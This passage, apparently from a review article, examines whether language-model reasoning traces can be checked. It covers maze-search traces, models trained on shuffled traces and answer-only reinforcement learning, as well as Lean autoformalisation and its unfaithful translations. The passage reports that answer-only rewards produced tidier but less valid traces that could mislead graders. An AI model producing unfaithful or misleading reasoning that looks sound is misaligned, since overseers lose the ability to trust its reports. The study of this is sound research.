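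A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. It ranks each cell *n* by *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest *f*, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it works backwards to recover the route. The trace has a "create" line for each cell added to the list and a "close" line for each cell explored.

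Suppose the start is in column 1, row 3 and the goal is in column 2, row 5. The trace has just closed the start cell. Here are two possible next lines:

| Next line | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| create 1 4 c1 c2 | Add the cell above the start, 1 move from the start and at least 2 from the goal | Valid, unless the cell is a wall |
| close 2 4 c2 c1 | Explore the cell to the right of that one, 2 moves from the start and at least 1 from the goal | Invalid, because no earlier line created this cell |

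A human reader might accept the second line, because the cell could well be free and on the shortest route, and the missing lines look like steps too obvious to write down. The validator, however, replays the operations in order and rejects the whole trace if any operation is illegal. It also rejects a trace that contains a malformed line, enters a wall, creates a cell that is not next to the last closed one, never closes the goal, or leads to a different route from the one the model gives as its answer.

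Even this standard involves choices. The published list of faults omits wrong costs and closing cells in the wrong order, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily an exact run of A*. The rule about different routes also counts a mismatch between trace and answer as a fault in the trace, so in a maze with loops, a model could write a faultless search, then give another legal route, and the validator would mark the trace invalid.

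### Correct routes after invalid searches

The models had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no earlier training on text. One learned from 500,000 mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. Another learned from 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. Valmeekam and colleagues tested both on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds.

The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct routes followed a valid trace, meaning the search record before the route had no faults. The random-wall model solved 56.2% of new random-wall mazes, but only 81.1% of its correct routes followed a valid trace.

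For the random-wall model, a valid trace was a good but imperfect sign of a correct route, so the paper's description of a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces is too strong. The paper's breakdown of faults implies that, over all five kinds of maze, the model wrote a valid trace before 86% of its correct routes. At most 14% of its wrong routes followed a search that reached the goal without an illegal operation.

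The 81.1% is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the training with different random starting weights, they reported 58.9% for the same kind of maze. But every validity figure for that second run is just below the share of mazes solved, so these may be percentages of all answers rather than of correct answers. In that case, the figure comparable to 81.1% would be about 91%.

To test harder problems, they trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens:

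| Length of the A* trace, in tokens | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct routes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The 51.8% should be compared with this model's 87.9%, not with the other model's 97.7%. It is based on only 81 correct routes, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points, but the fall from 87.9% is much too large to be due to chance.

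Some of the fall occurs simply because longer traces have more places to go wrong. If each operation takes five tokens, the hardest mazes need about 850 operations. A model that made independent errors at a rate of one in 1,300 operations would write a fully valid trace 52% of the time. At the error rate implied by the familiar mazes, about one in 3,500, it would do so 78% of the time. So the model probably became less reliable at each operation, but even on the hardest mazes its typical trace could have been almost entirely correct.

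Trace length can also mislead a reader who takes it as a sign of careful work. The Wilson model's traces were longer when A* needed a longer search on Wilson mazes (rank correlation 0.98), but not on random-wall mazes (0.02). On 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A* would need hardly any search, the model solved five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

### Traces from the wrong maze

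Valmeekam and colleagues then tested whether the traces had to match their mazes. They kept each training maze paired with its correct route but shuffled the traces, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Familiar mazes solved | Unfamiliar caves solved | Valid traces among correct routes, familiar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
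| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

The caves were made by a random walk that carves open chambers and looping corridors. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved at least as many familiar mazes as the normally trained models. The 3.4-point gap on Wilson mazes could be chance, but the 33-point gap on random-wall mazes is too large to be. The swapped model also scored higher when the researchers changed the starting weights or reshuffled the traces.

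Someone who read a swapped trace without comparing it with the maze would see a methodical search ending at a goal, and the correct route after it would seem to confirm that the search had worked. The program finds the fault at once, often because the trace begins by closing a cell that was never created in this maze.

The swapped traces must help somehow, because the model trained without traces solved only 10.0% of Wilson mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues think a consistent pattern matters more than correct content. In a smaller experiment, accuracy dipped when they swapped some of the traces but recovered when they swapped them all. Alternatively, the extra tokens may help by giving the model more computation before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* cites a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought.

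The advantage of swapped traces did not carry over to a larger model that had already learned language. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, this time with each operation written as an English sentence:

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
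| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The model trained on correct traces did better than the one trained on swapped traces on all five kinds of maze. On the three kinds without loops, whenever it produced a correct route, its trace was also valid. The researchers call these results largely consistent with the main experiment because the model trained on swapped traces still did much better than the original Qwen model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But training on the routes alone worked slightly better than training on swapped traces on the mazes without loops, and much better on the caves. The improvement in this model therefore seems to have come from the correct routes and not from the irrelevant traces.

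### Rewarding only the route

The researchers next trained the small models with the group-based reinforcement learning method used for DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded correct routes regardless of the content of the trace.

The random-wall model's accuracy on its familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Newly solved mazes with invalid traces explain only part of this drop. The share of all mazes it solved with a valid trace also fell, from about 46% to 39%, so training must have replaced some valid traces with invalid ones.

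The traces became better formed but less valid. Across all five kinds of maze, the share of traces that failed because of a malformed line fell from 31% to 22%, while the share that failed by closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. A grader who judged these traces by how tidy they looked could have concluded that the reasoning had improved.

The Wilson model did not show this trade-off. Its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the validity of its traces rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The version trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy while the validity of its traces stayed at zero. Rewarding correct answers can therefore leave trace validity unchanged or make it worse, and final accuracy does not show which.

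### Question answering with checkable steps

In their fine-tuning experiments, Bhambri and colleagues used rule-built traces of the kind their readers had found so clear, and false ones of the same form. In one example, the question is where else a man worked while he was employed by Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. In the correct trace, the relation between the two periods is "during", and the quoted fact is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A program can check both the relation and the fact against a key.

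The researchers trained a version of each model on correct traces, on false ones and on answers alone, always with correct answers. CoTemp contains questions about overlapping periods like the one above, MARCO contains real search queries with passages from the web, and bAbI contains short reading puzzles. These are the shares of test questions that each model answered correctly:

| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | False traces |
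|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces beat false ones in four of the seven comparisons. False traces had a clear advantage only with the small models on CoTemp, and the larger Llama model did worst with them. Correct traces therefore don't guarantee better answers, but these results don't show that false traces are generally as good.

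Bhambri and colleagues also report that the models answered correctly after a faulty trace on 71.5% of bAbI questions, while both the trace and the answer were right on 22.6%. Some of the faults may have mattered little. In one printed trace, Qwen wrongly calls the two periods of employment "equal" but then quotes the exact fact needed to answer the question.

One result casts some doubt on the comparison. On MARCO, both models chose the right passage more often after training on traces with wrong passages than after training on correct ones (52.5% versus 40.6% for Qwen). Either the wrong passages sometimes contained useful information, or the check did not reliably separate right choices from wrong ones.

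The paper also reports that a statistical test found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, and presents this as proof that the two are independent. But a test can miss a real link, and this one covered only models trained on false traces, which produced few correct traces.

### Real programs and known derivations

Reasoning about computer programs can also be checked, because running a program shows exactly what each line does. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked four reasoning models to work out what 427 Python programs would do with various inputs, and ran the programs to get the correct results. The models were right about 85–98% of the time, depending on the model, the programs and the kind of input.

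The researchers checked the steps by hand. Three read the traces that ended in a wrong output and marked where each first departed from the program, and three others reviewed the labels. Some errors needed little interpretation, such as evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8. Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors like this one.

In about 8% of the failures on valid inputs, Abdollahi and colleagues judged that the model had followed the program correctly and then misreported the result. For example, one trace arrived at the text "aaayyyaba" but gave the answer as "aaayyyaab". A grader who infers bad reasoning from a wrong answer would misjudge these traces. The researchers didn't examine traces with correct outputs, so they can't say how often a model reached the right result through a wrong step.

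Logic puzzles with known derivations let researchers compare a model's written steps with the steps needed to solve the puzzle. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, used PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false puzzles together with their solutions. They chose puzzles with irrelevant statements and with premises that are false in the real world, so that a model couldn't rely on general knowledge.

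The models answered in ordinary English, which the researchers had to convert into a form a program could compare. Saparov and He, who created PrOntoQA, had used a parser with a simple grammar and marked a proof incorrect if the parser couldn't read it, so a model could fail because of unusual wording. McGinness and Baumgartner instead used the language-processing tool spaCy to convert sentences into standard facts and rules. This method accepts more varied wording, but it depends on spaCy correctly identifying, for example, what each pronoun refers to. They also did part of the checking by hand.

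They found a weak to medium positive correlation between including all the required steps and giving the right answer. The models date from 2024, so the size of this correlation is weak evidence about current ones. A trace passed if it contained every step of the known derivation, even if it also contained extra steps, so a model could include a false statement and still pass. The maze validator, by contrast, failed a trace for a single illegal operation.

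The standard for a correct proof can change how closely reasoning appears to be linked to answers. According to McGinness and Baumgartner, Saparov and He found only a weak correlation between correct answers and perfect proofs, but a much stronger one when they allowed proofs to skip steps. Researchers who require perfect proofs will count many useful arguments as failures.

### What carries over to large models

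The maze experiments show that a model can be trained to give correct answers after traces unrelated to the problem. A correct answer therefore doesn't mean that the reasoning before it is correct. This conclusion doesn't depend on a human or a model judging the reasoning, and a better model would not overturn it.

The experiments don't show how often large models reason badly on the way to correct answers, or whether people and model judges can grade English well. The maze validator doesn't distinguish a search with one slip in 850 operations from a search through a different maze. A slip may also be in a part of the search that doesn't affect the final route, like the abandoned errors Lee and colleagues found in long mathematical traces. The small models had never learned English, and nobody deliberately trains commercial models on shuffled traces. Applying the results to a large model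 that writes English is an analogy, and the Qwen3-8B results show that the analogy can fail even on the same mazes.

### Should traces count as reasoning?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling the text a model produces before its answer a reasoning or thinking trace, because these names encourage people to trust answers because of text that may not support them. They also think the names lead researchers into unpromising work, such as treating longer traces as evidence of harder thinking.

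Besides the mazes, Kambhampati and colleagues cite another group's finding that a small model improved even when trained on solutions with largely incorrect mathematical operations. They also point to DeepSeek, which retrained an early version of R1 to stop it mixing English and Chinese. They say the retraining made its answers less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of its traces.

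Their alternative is to think of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* that makes a correct answer more likely:

*P*(the model solves *T* when given *T* + *A*) > *P*(the model solves *T* when given *T* alone).

Training would then teach the model to write a suitable *A* for each task. On this account, *A* doesn't have to be a valid argument, or even readable, though it could be one, since a valid argument might be the most helpful text to add. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative. They accept that some traces may contain passages that people can interpret as reasoning, but claim that users can't rely on this.

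They recommend checking the solution itself instead. That works for a maze or a program, where the solution is separate from the trace. But a proof is itself the solution, so somebody still has to judge its steps. Their objection is also weaker against a grader who asks only whether the written steps are valid.

Other researchers share some of these doubts. In Quanta Magazine, Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic says that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage models to write faithful traces. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that traces may not reflect what happens inside a model. She accepts that a system nobody understands can still be useful, but she wants right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them.

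Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is much more dismissive of the critical research. He says the negative results Apple published in 2025 came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He was referring to Apple's tests of whether models could solve certain problems, not to the maze experiments. However, according to the article, every researcher interviewed accepted that negative findings on certain reasoning tasks may not always generalise to the newest models.

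This is a good reason not to apply the maze percentages to current models, but it isn't evidence that their traces are valid. A newer model may solve problems that an older one couldn't, but the random-wall model also solved many more mazes after reinforcement learning, even though its traces got worse.

Outside researchers can't easily settle the question, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces. Bubeck argues that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, citing the chain of thought released with its proof on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. But according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A grader could judge the argument in that summary but couldn't tell from it how many faults the original trace contained.

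## Translating informal reasoning into formal or executable form

The maze models wrote traces in a code that a program could check directly. An argument in ordinary English has to be translated into a formal language such as Lean before a program can check it the same way. In Lean, both the theorem and its proof are code. A small, trusted program called the kernel checks every inference (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026, *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*). Programs like Lean are called proof assistants, and automatic translation into their languages is called autoformalisation. Language models now do much of this translation.

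If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel cannot check whether that statement means the same as the English one.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose someone claims that there are positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* for which

*x*/(*y* + *z*) + *y*/(*x* + *z*) + *z*/(*x* + *y*) = 4.

The claim is true but hard to prove, because the numbers in the smallest solution have about 80 digits each. A translator might write "there exist integers *x*, *y* and *z*" and forget to say that they are positive. Lean would then accept a one-line proof with *x* = 11, *y* = 4 and *z* = −1, since 11/3 + 4/10 − 1/15 = 4. This proof is correct, but it proves a different and much easier theorem.

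A reader can catch this mistake by comparing one line of Lean with one line of English, without reading the proof. Formal proofs appeal to graders mainly because graders only need to judge the statement and the definitions it uses, but those definitions can differ from what a reader would expect.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, discuss a textbook statement that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A model translated this into Lean almost word for word, but Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation without containing the identity matrix, so the translated theorem is false. Two model judges gave the translation 10 and 6 out of 10, and three human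 reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

### How often translations are faithful

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models correctly translate theorem statements, without their proofs, into Lean. They gave 227 statements from university textbooks to several systems, including an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and test its code in Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled (Lean could process it without errors) and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

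The agent's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted translations for only 57.7%. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and by majority vote found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert checked 70 translations that both judges had accepted and agreed with the judges on 67. These figures suggest that about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful, and that about 30% of those that compiled were unfaithful.

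Access to Lean's error messages led GPT-5.2 to produce many more translations that the judges accepted, but also more that compiled and were rejected. Without any tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. When it could see the error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps changing a statement until it compiles may change what the statement means.

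Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt and no tools, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the translations from both. It rejected 54 others that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these 54 and found only four real translation errors. They attributed the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, defects in the textbook statements, or both.

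This review has weaknesses, since Opus was partly judging its own work, nobody checked the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the public textbooks in training. But some of GPT-5.2's mistakes can be shown without trusting another judge. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean could prove equivalent.

Rejections also become less reliable as translators improve, just as approvals are less reliable when most proofs are wrong. If a judge misjudges 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% of translations are unfaithful.

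Human reviewers do not judge translations consistently either. On 69 rejected translations, pairs of reviewers agreed 70–75% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12–0.27. These were difficult cases, and most were unfaithful, which lowers kappa. Still, the translation step brings back the disagreement that formal proof was meant to remove.

### Testing a translation with Lean

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check whether a translation preserves a theorem's meaning. For each theorem, experts approve a correct formal version and a set of smaller theorems, called shadows, that are together equivalent to it. For the theorem "every *A* is both *B* and *C*", the shadows could be "every *A* is *B*" and "every *A* is *C*". A new translation has to imply each shadow, and the shadows together have to imply the translation. A translation that leaves out *C* fails the first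 test, and one that adds a claim fails the second.

In formal logic, any two true statements imply each other, so a test that accepted any proof of such an implication could pass an unrelated theorem. Han and colleagues avoid this by preparing the proofs for the tests in advance. Most of these proofs are a single basic command that works only if the translation has the right content.

The evaluation used 178 problems at postgraduate to research level and required a formal proof as well as a statement. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and extra Lean tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% passed the shadow tests. This is far below the 83% for newer models on textbook statements, but the problems were harder, the model was older, and it also had to prove its statements.

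The shadow tests agreed with experts on 98.8% of the outputs they compared. Most of these outputs were wrong, so a test that rejected everything would have agreed on about 82%, which is still much lower. However, an expert must first write a formal reference statement for each theorem, and may get it wrong. Han and colleagues withdrew one problem because its reference statement was wrong.

Human-labelled data is limited for judges that don't need a reference. *MechAlign* (2026) lists two test sets with 200 labelled examples each and one with 3,752.

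### Replacing a proof or checking it

Someone grading the original argument cares whether the formal proof follows it, but a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true does not.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example in which translating a proof removes its error. The theorem is that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, although *p*(0) is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is correct, but a grader who passed the original proof on this basis would be wrong.

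A model that has to produce code that compiles must repair or replace any false step. It may also replace a sound argument with an easier one. In one example, the model dropped a change of coordinates from a correct proof because it could complete the proof without it.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code have the same kind of mismatch. In one lemma, the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. In a later estimate, both the bound and the proof method differ. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

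Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. This worst-case result rules out a translator that always works, but it doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary papers.

A translation can be used to check the original argument if the translator keeps its steps and records every change. *KAPPA* (2026) describes tools for doing this with statistics papers. In one paper already known to contain an error, Lean refuted an intermediate claim by showing it fails at *x* = 0. The report recorded this as a gap in the argument that did not endanger the theorem. In another case, the tools found a counterexample that met every printed condition of a proposition, and recorded this as an error in the result. Because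 the two verdicts are kept separate, an author can tell whether to repair the proof or withdraw the claim.

Formalisation also exposes conditions that authors left out or misprinted. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that a published theorem in quantum computing required *k* ≥ *md* where the proof needed *k* ≥ 400*md*. The conclusion holds under the corrected condition. Mejari and colleagues formalised a classic lemma from control engineering and found that it holds with probability 1 but not in every possible case, although its wording may suggest otherwise. A human reader could easily supply the right meaning for either statement without noticing that it differs from what is written.

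A paper's author is often the best person to say what it was supposed to mean. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that shows each condition of a Lean theorem next to the matching assumption in the paper and marks conditions that the paper leaves implicit. The author can then approve the translation without reading the Lean proof. In one paper on causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result. Relying on the author works less well when a language model wrote the proof, because the model may invent a justification when asked.

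### When a step does not translate

Translating a solution one step at a time stays closer to the original, but errors add up. *Safe* (2025) describes a system that translates each step into a separate Lean statement. By the paper's counts, 30,809 of 43,652 steps (70.6%) produced valid Lean code, although it reports the rate as 72.2%. GPT-4o-mini judged that 80.9% of the valid translations matched the original. On these figures, the system translated about 57% of steps faithfully. If failures were independent, it would translate every step of a five-step solution faithfully only about 6% of the time.

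A step may be correct even if it fails to translate or Lean can't prove it. The model may have written bad code, missed a theorem in the library, or run out of time. *Magenta* (2026) asks a DeepSeek model whether each failure comes from the code or from the mathematics. The prompt tells it to attribute the failure to the code if the evidence is unclear. That avoids rejecting sound mathematics because of a typing error, but a language model again decides whether the reasoning is wrong.

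### Turning everyday reasoning into logic

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method outside mathematics. A language model translates each step of a trace into first-order logic, which can express statements such as "every child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies". A program called a solver then checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones. If it doesn't, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source documents or common sense, and the solver checks again.

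In their example, Charlie was born in 2005, and one step in the trace is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the system makes it follow by adding the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

Feng and colleagues wrongly say that their system would report a contradiction if the trace had instead said "at most 15". Someone who is at most 18 could also be at most 15, so the new claim is unsupported but not contradicted. To refute it, the system would need another premise, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus one. Even the designers of a logical checker can read an unstated premise into an argument without noticing.

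They tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. The last column of this table is calculated from their other figures.

| Questions | Traces that passed | Correct answers among these | Correct answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

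Passing the system's check was a good sign that the answer was right in the logic puzzles, but hardly any indication of it in biomedicine. The system also rejected most of the traces with correct answers in biomedicine and tax law. Some of those traces probably contained bad reasoning, but the published figures don't show how many, because they compare the system's verdicts with final answers and not with labels for the steps.

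The solver can't check whether the added premises are true, so Feng and colleagues used a model to judge them. The model rated 84–93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the questions. A list of premises is easier for a person to review than a long trace, but the hard part of grading is now checking the premises rather than the logic, and the result again depends on how often the judge is wrong.

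### Correct equations, wrong plan

Arithmetic is the easiest part of a trace to check by program. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tested how much this helps with grade-school word problems. It used LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model that solved only 27.8% of them. In 67.1% of the failed solutions, every equation was true, so checking the arithmetic would not have caught the error.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, then 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are correct, but there was no reason to multiply the eggs by the number she ate.

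A checker can't detect a wrong plan by looking only at the equations. Hegde's detector also checked, among other things, whether the solution used the numbers in the question, but it flagged only 12% of solutions with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions.

Her alternative treats the written solution as a small program. The test changes one number in the question, runs the program to predict the model's answer, and then gives the model the changed question. If Janet charges $5 instead of $2, the written method predicts 5 × 41 = 205. The model answered 450, so the solution failed the test.

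A valid test existed for 71.0% of the questions. These are the results for the 847 of them on which the model's first solution could be read by the program:

| Test result | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's new answer matched | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Model's new answer did not match | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |

A match is fairly good evidence that a solution is correct, given that only 31.6% of these solutions were correct overall. A mismatch is weaker evidence that a solution is wrong, because the test failed 45.5% of the correct solutions. The model also got most of the changed questions wrong, so its new answer often differed from the one the right method would give.

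The test measures whether the model's behavior matches its written method, not whether that method is valid, so it is closer to a test of faithfulness. If the model misreads both versions of the question in the same way, the prediction will match and the wrong solution will pass. A stronger model, which Hegde didn't test, would probably cause fewer false alarms, but its mistakes might also be more consistent and therefore harder to catch.

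Using the test to choose between two attempts raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, which could be due to chance. The second attempt rarely fixed a wrong solution, so even a perfect test would have helped little.

### Refereeing and formalising the Kepler conjecture

Formal proofs could help graders most in research mathematics, because there is usually no known solution to compare with. The Kepler conjecture shows what formalisation can add to refereeing. It is the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%.

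Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years. They said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005.

Hales had already started a project to formalise the proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. They proved that for any arrangement of balls of radius 1 there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, the number of centres within distance *r* of the origin is at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*². A mathematician can compare this short statement with the conjecture in a few minutes.

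The formal proof removed the referees' remaining doubt about the theorem, but it didn't show that the text they had read was correct. Hales and his collaborators had reorganised the argument before formalising it and had published corrections to the original.

### First Proof and the 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten research questions whose answers they had found but not yet put online. *First Proof* (2026) explains that they posted the answers in encrypted form. Nobody trying the problems could read these reference solutions until they were released.

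OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round as an informal experiment whose solutions the organisers did not grade, so claims about who solved what in that round depend on the judgement of the people who happened to read each proof. For the second round, the organisers tested and graded four systems under formal rules.

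Reviewers can also wrongly reject a proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an apparent error in a proof about quantum games that was caused by the software used to extract text from the PDF. The software had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was valid for the altered formula but not for the one in the manuscript.

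The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October are a much larger test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and belong to 372 families of related results. OpenAI said some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

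Accounts differ on who found the sign error behind the three withdrawals. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. By late November, Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody has published an error rate for the collection, and the small number of withdrawals isn't a reliable guide to it, because most of the manuscripts may not have had a careful reader yet.

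Readers are scarce even for the formalised results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and that only one was verified in Lean. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement in that one matches the manuscript's result, and somebody has to read the proofs in the others. Twelve referees needed about four years for the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

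Sometimes outsiders can't check a proof because it hasn't been released. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Where translation works

Translation works best where a formal library already contains the necessary definitions. The statistics papers used to test *KAPPA* were chosen partly because Mathlib covers most of what their proofs need. In a field without such a library, the translator also has to write the definitions, and each one could change the original meaning. In *PaperFormalizer*, the Lean version of a single paper runs to about 26,000 lines.

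Claims about computer code are also good candidates for translation. A grader can check a claim about one input by running the program, as Abdollahi and colleagues did, but a claim about every possible input needs a proof. To check a claim that the program does what its user wanted, somebody has to write down what the user wanted.

Nobody has a reliable way to translate reasoning whose steps are only probable, such as the doctor's diagnosis of streptococcus from a sore throat, a fever and a positive swab. Adding the premise that everyone with these signs is ill because of streptococcus would make the step valid, but the premise is false. A translator could instead write the step as a probability, but then someone would have to estimate how many people with a sore throat and a fever carry the bacterium harmlessly. Long exploratory traces cause a different problem, because Hegde's program can't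 distinguish an equation the model presents as true from one it is only trying out or has just retracted. The program could therefore penalize a model for a mistake it had already corrected.
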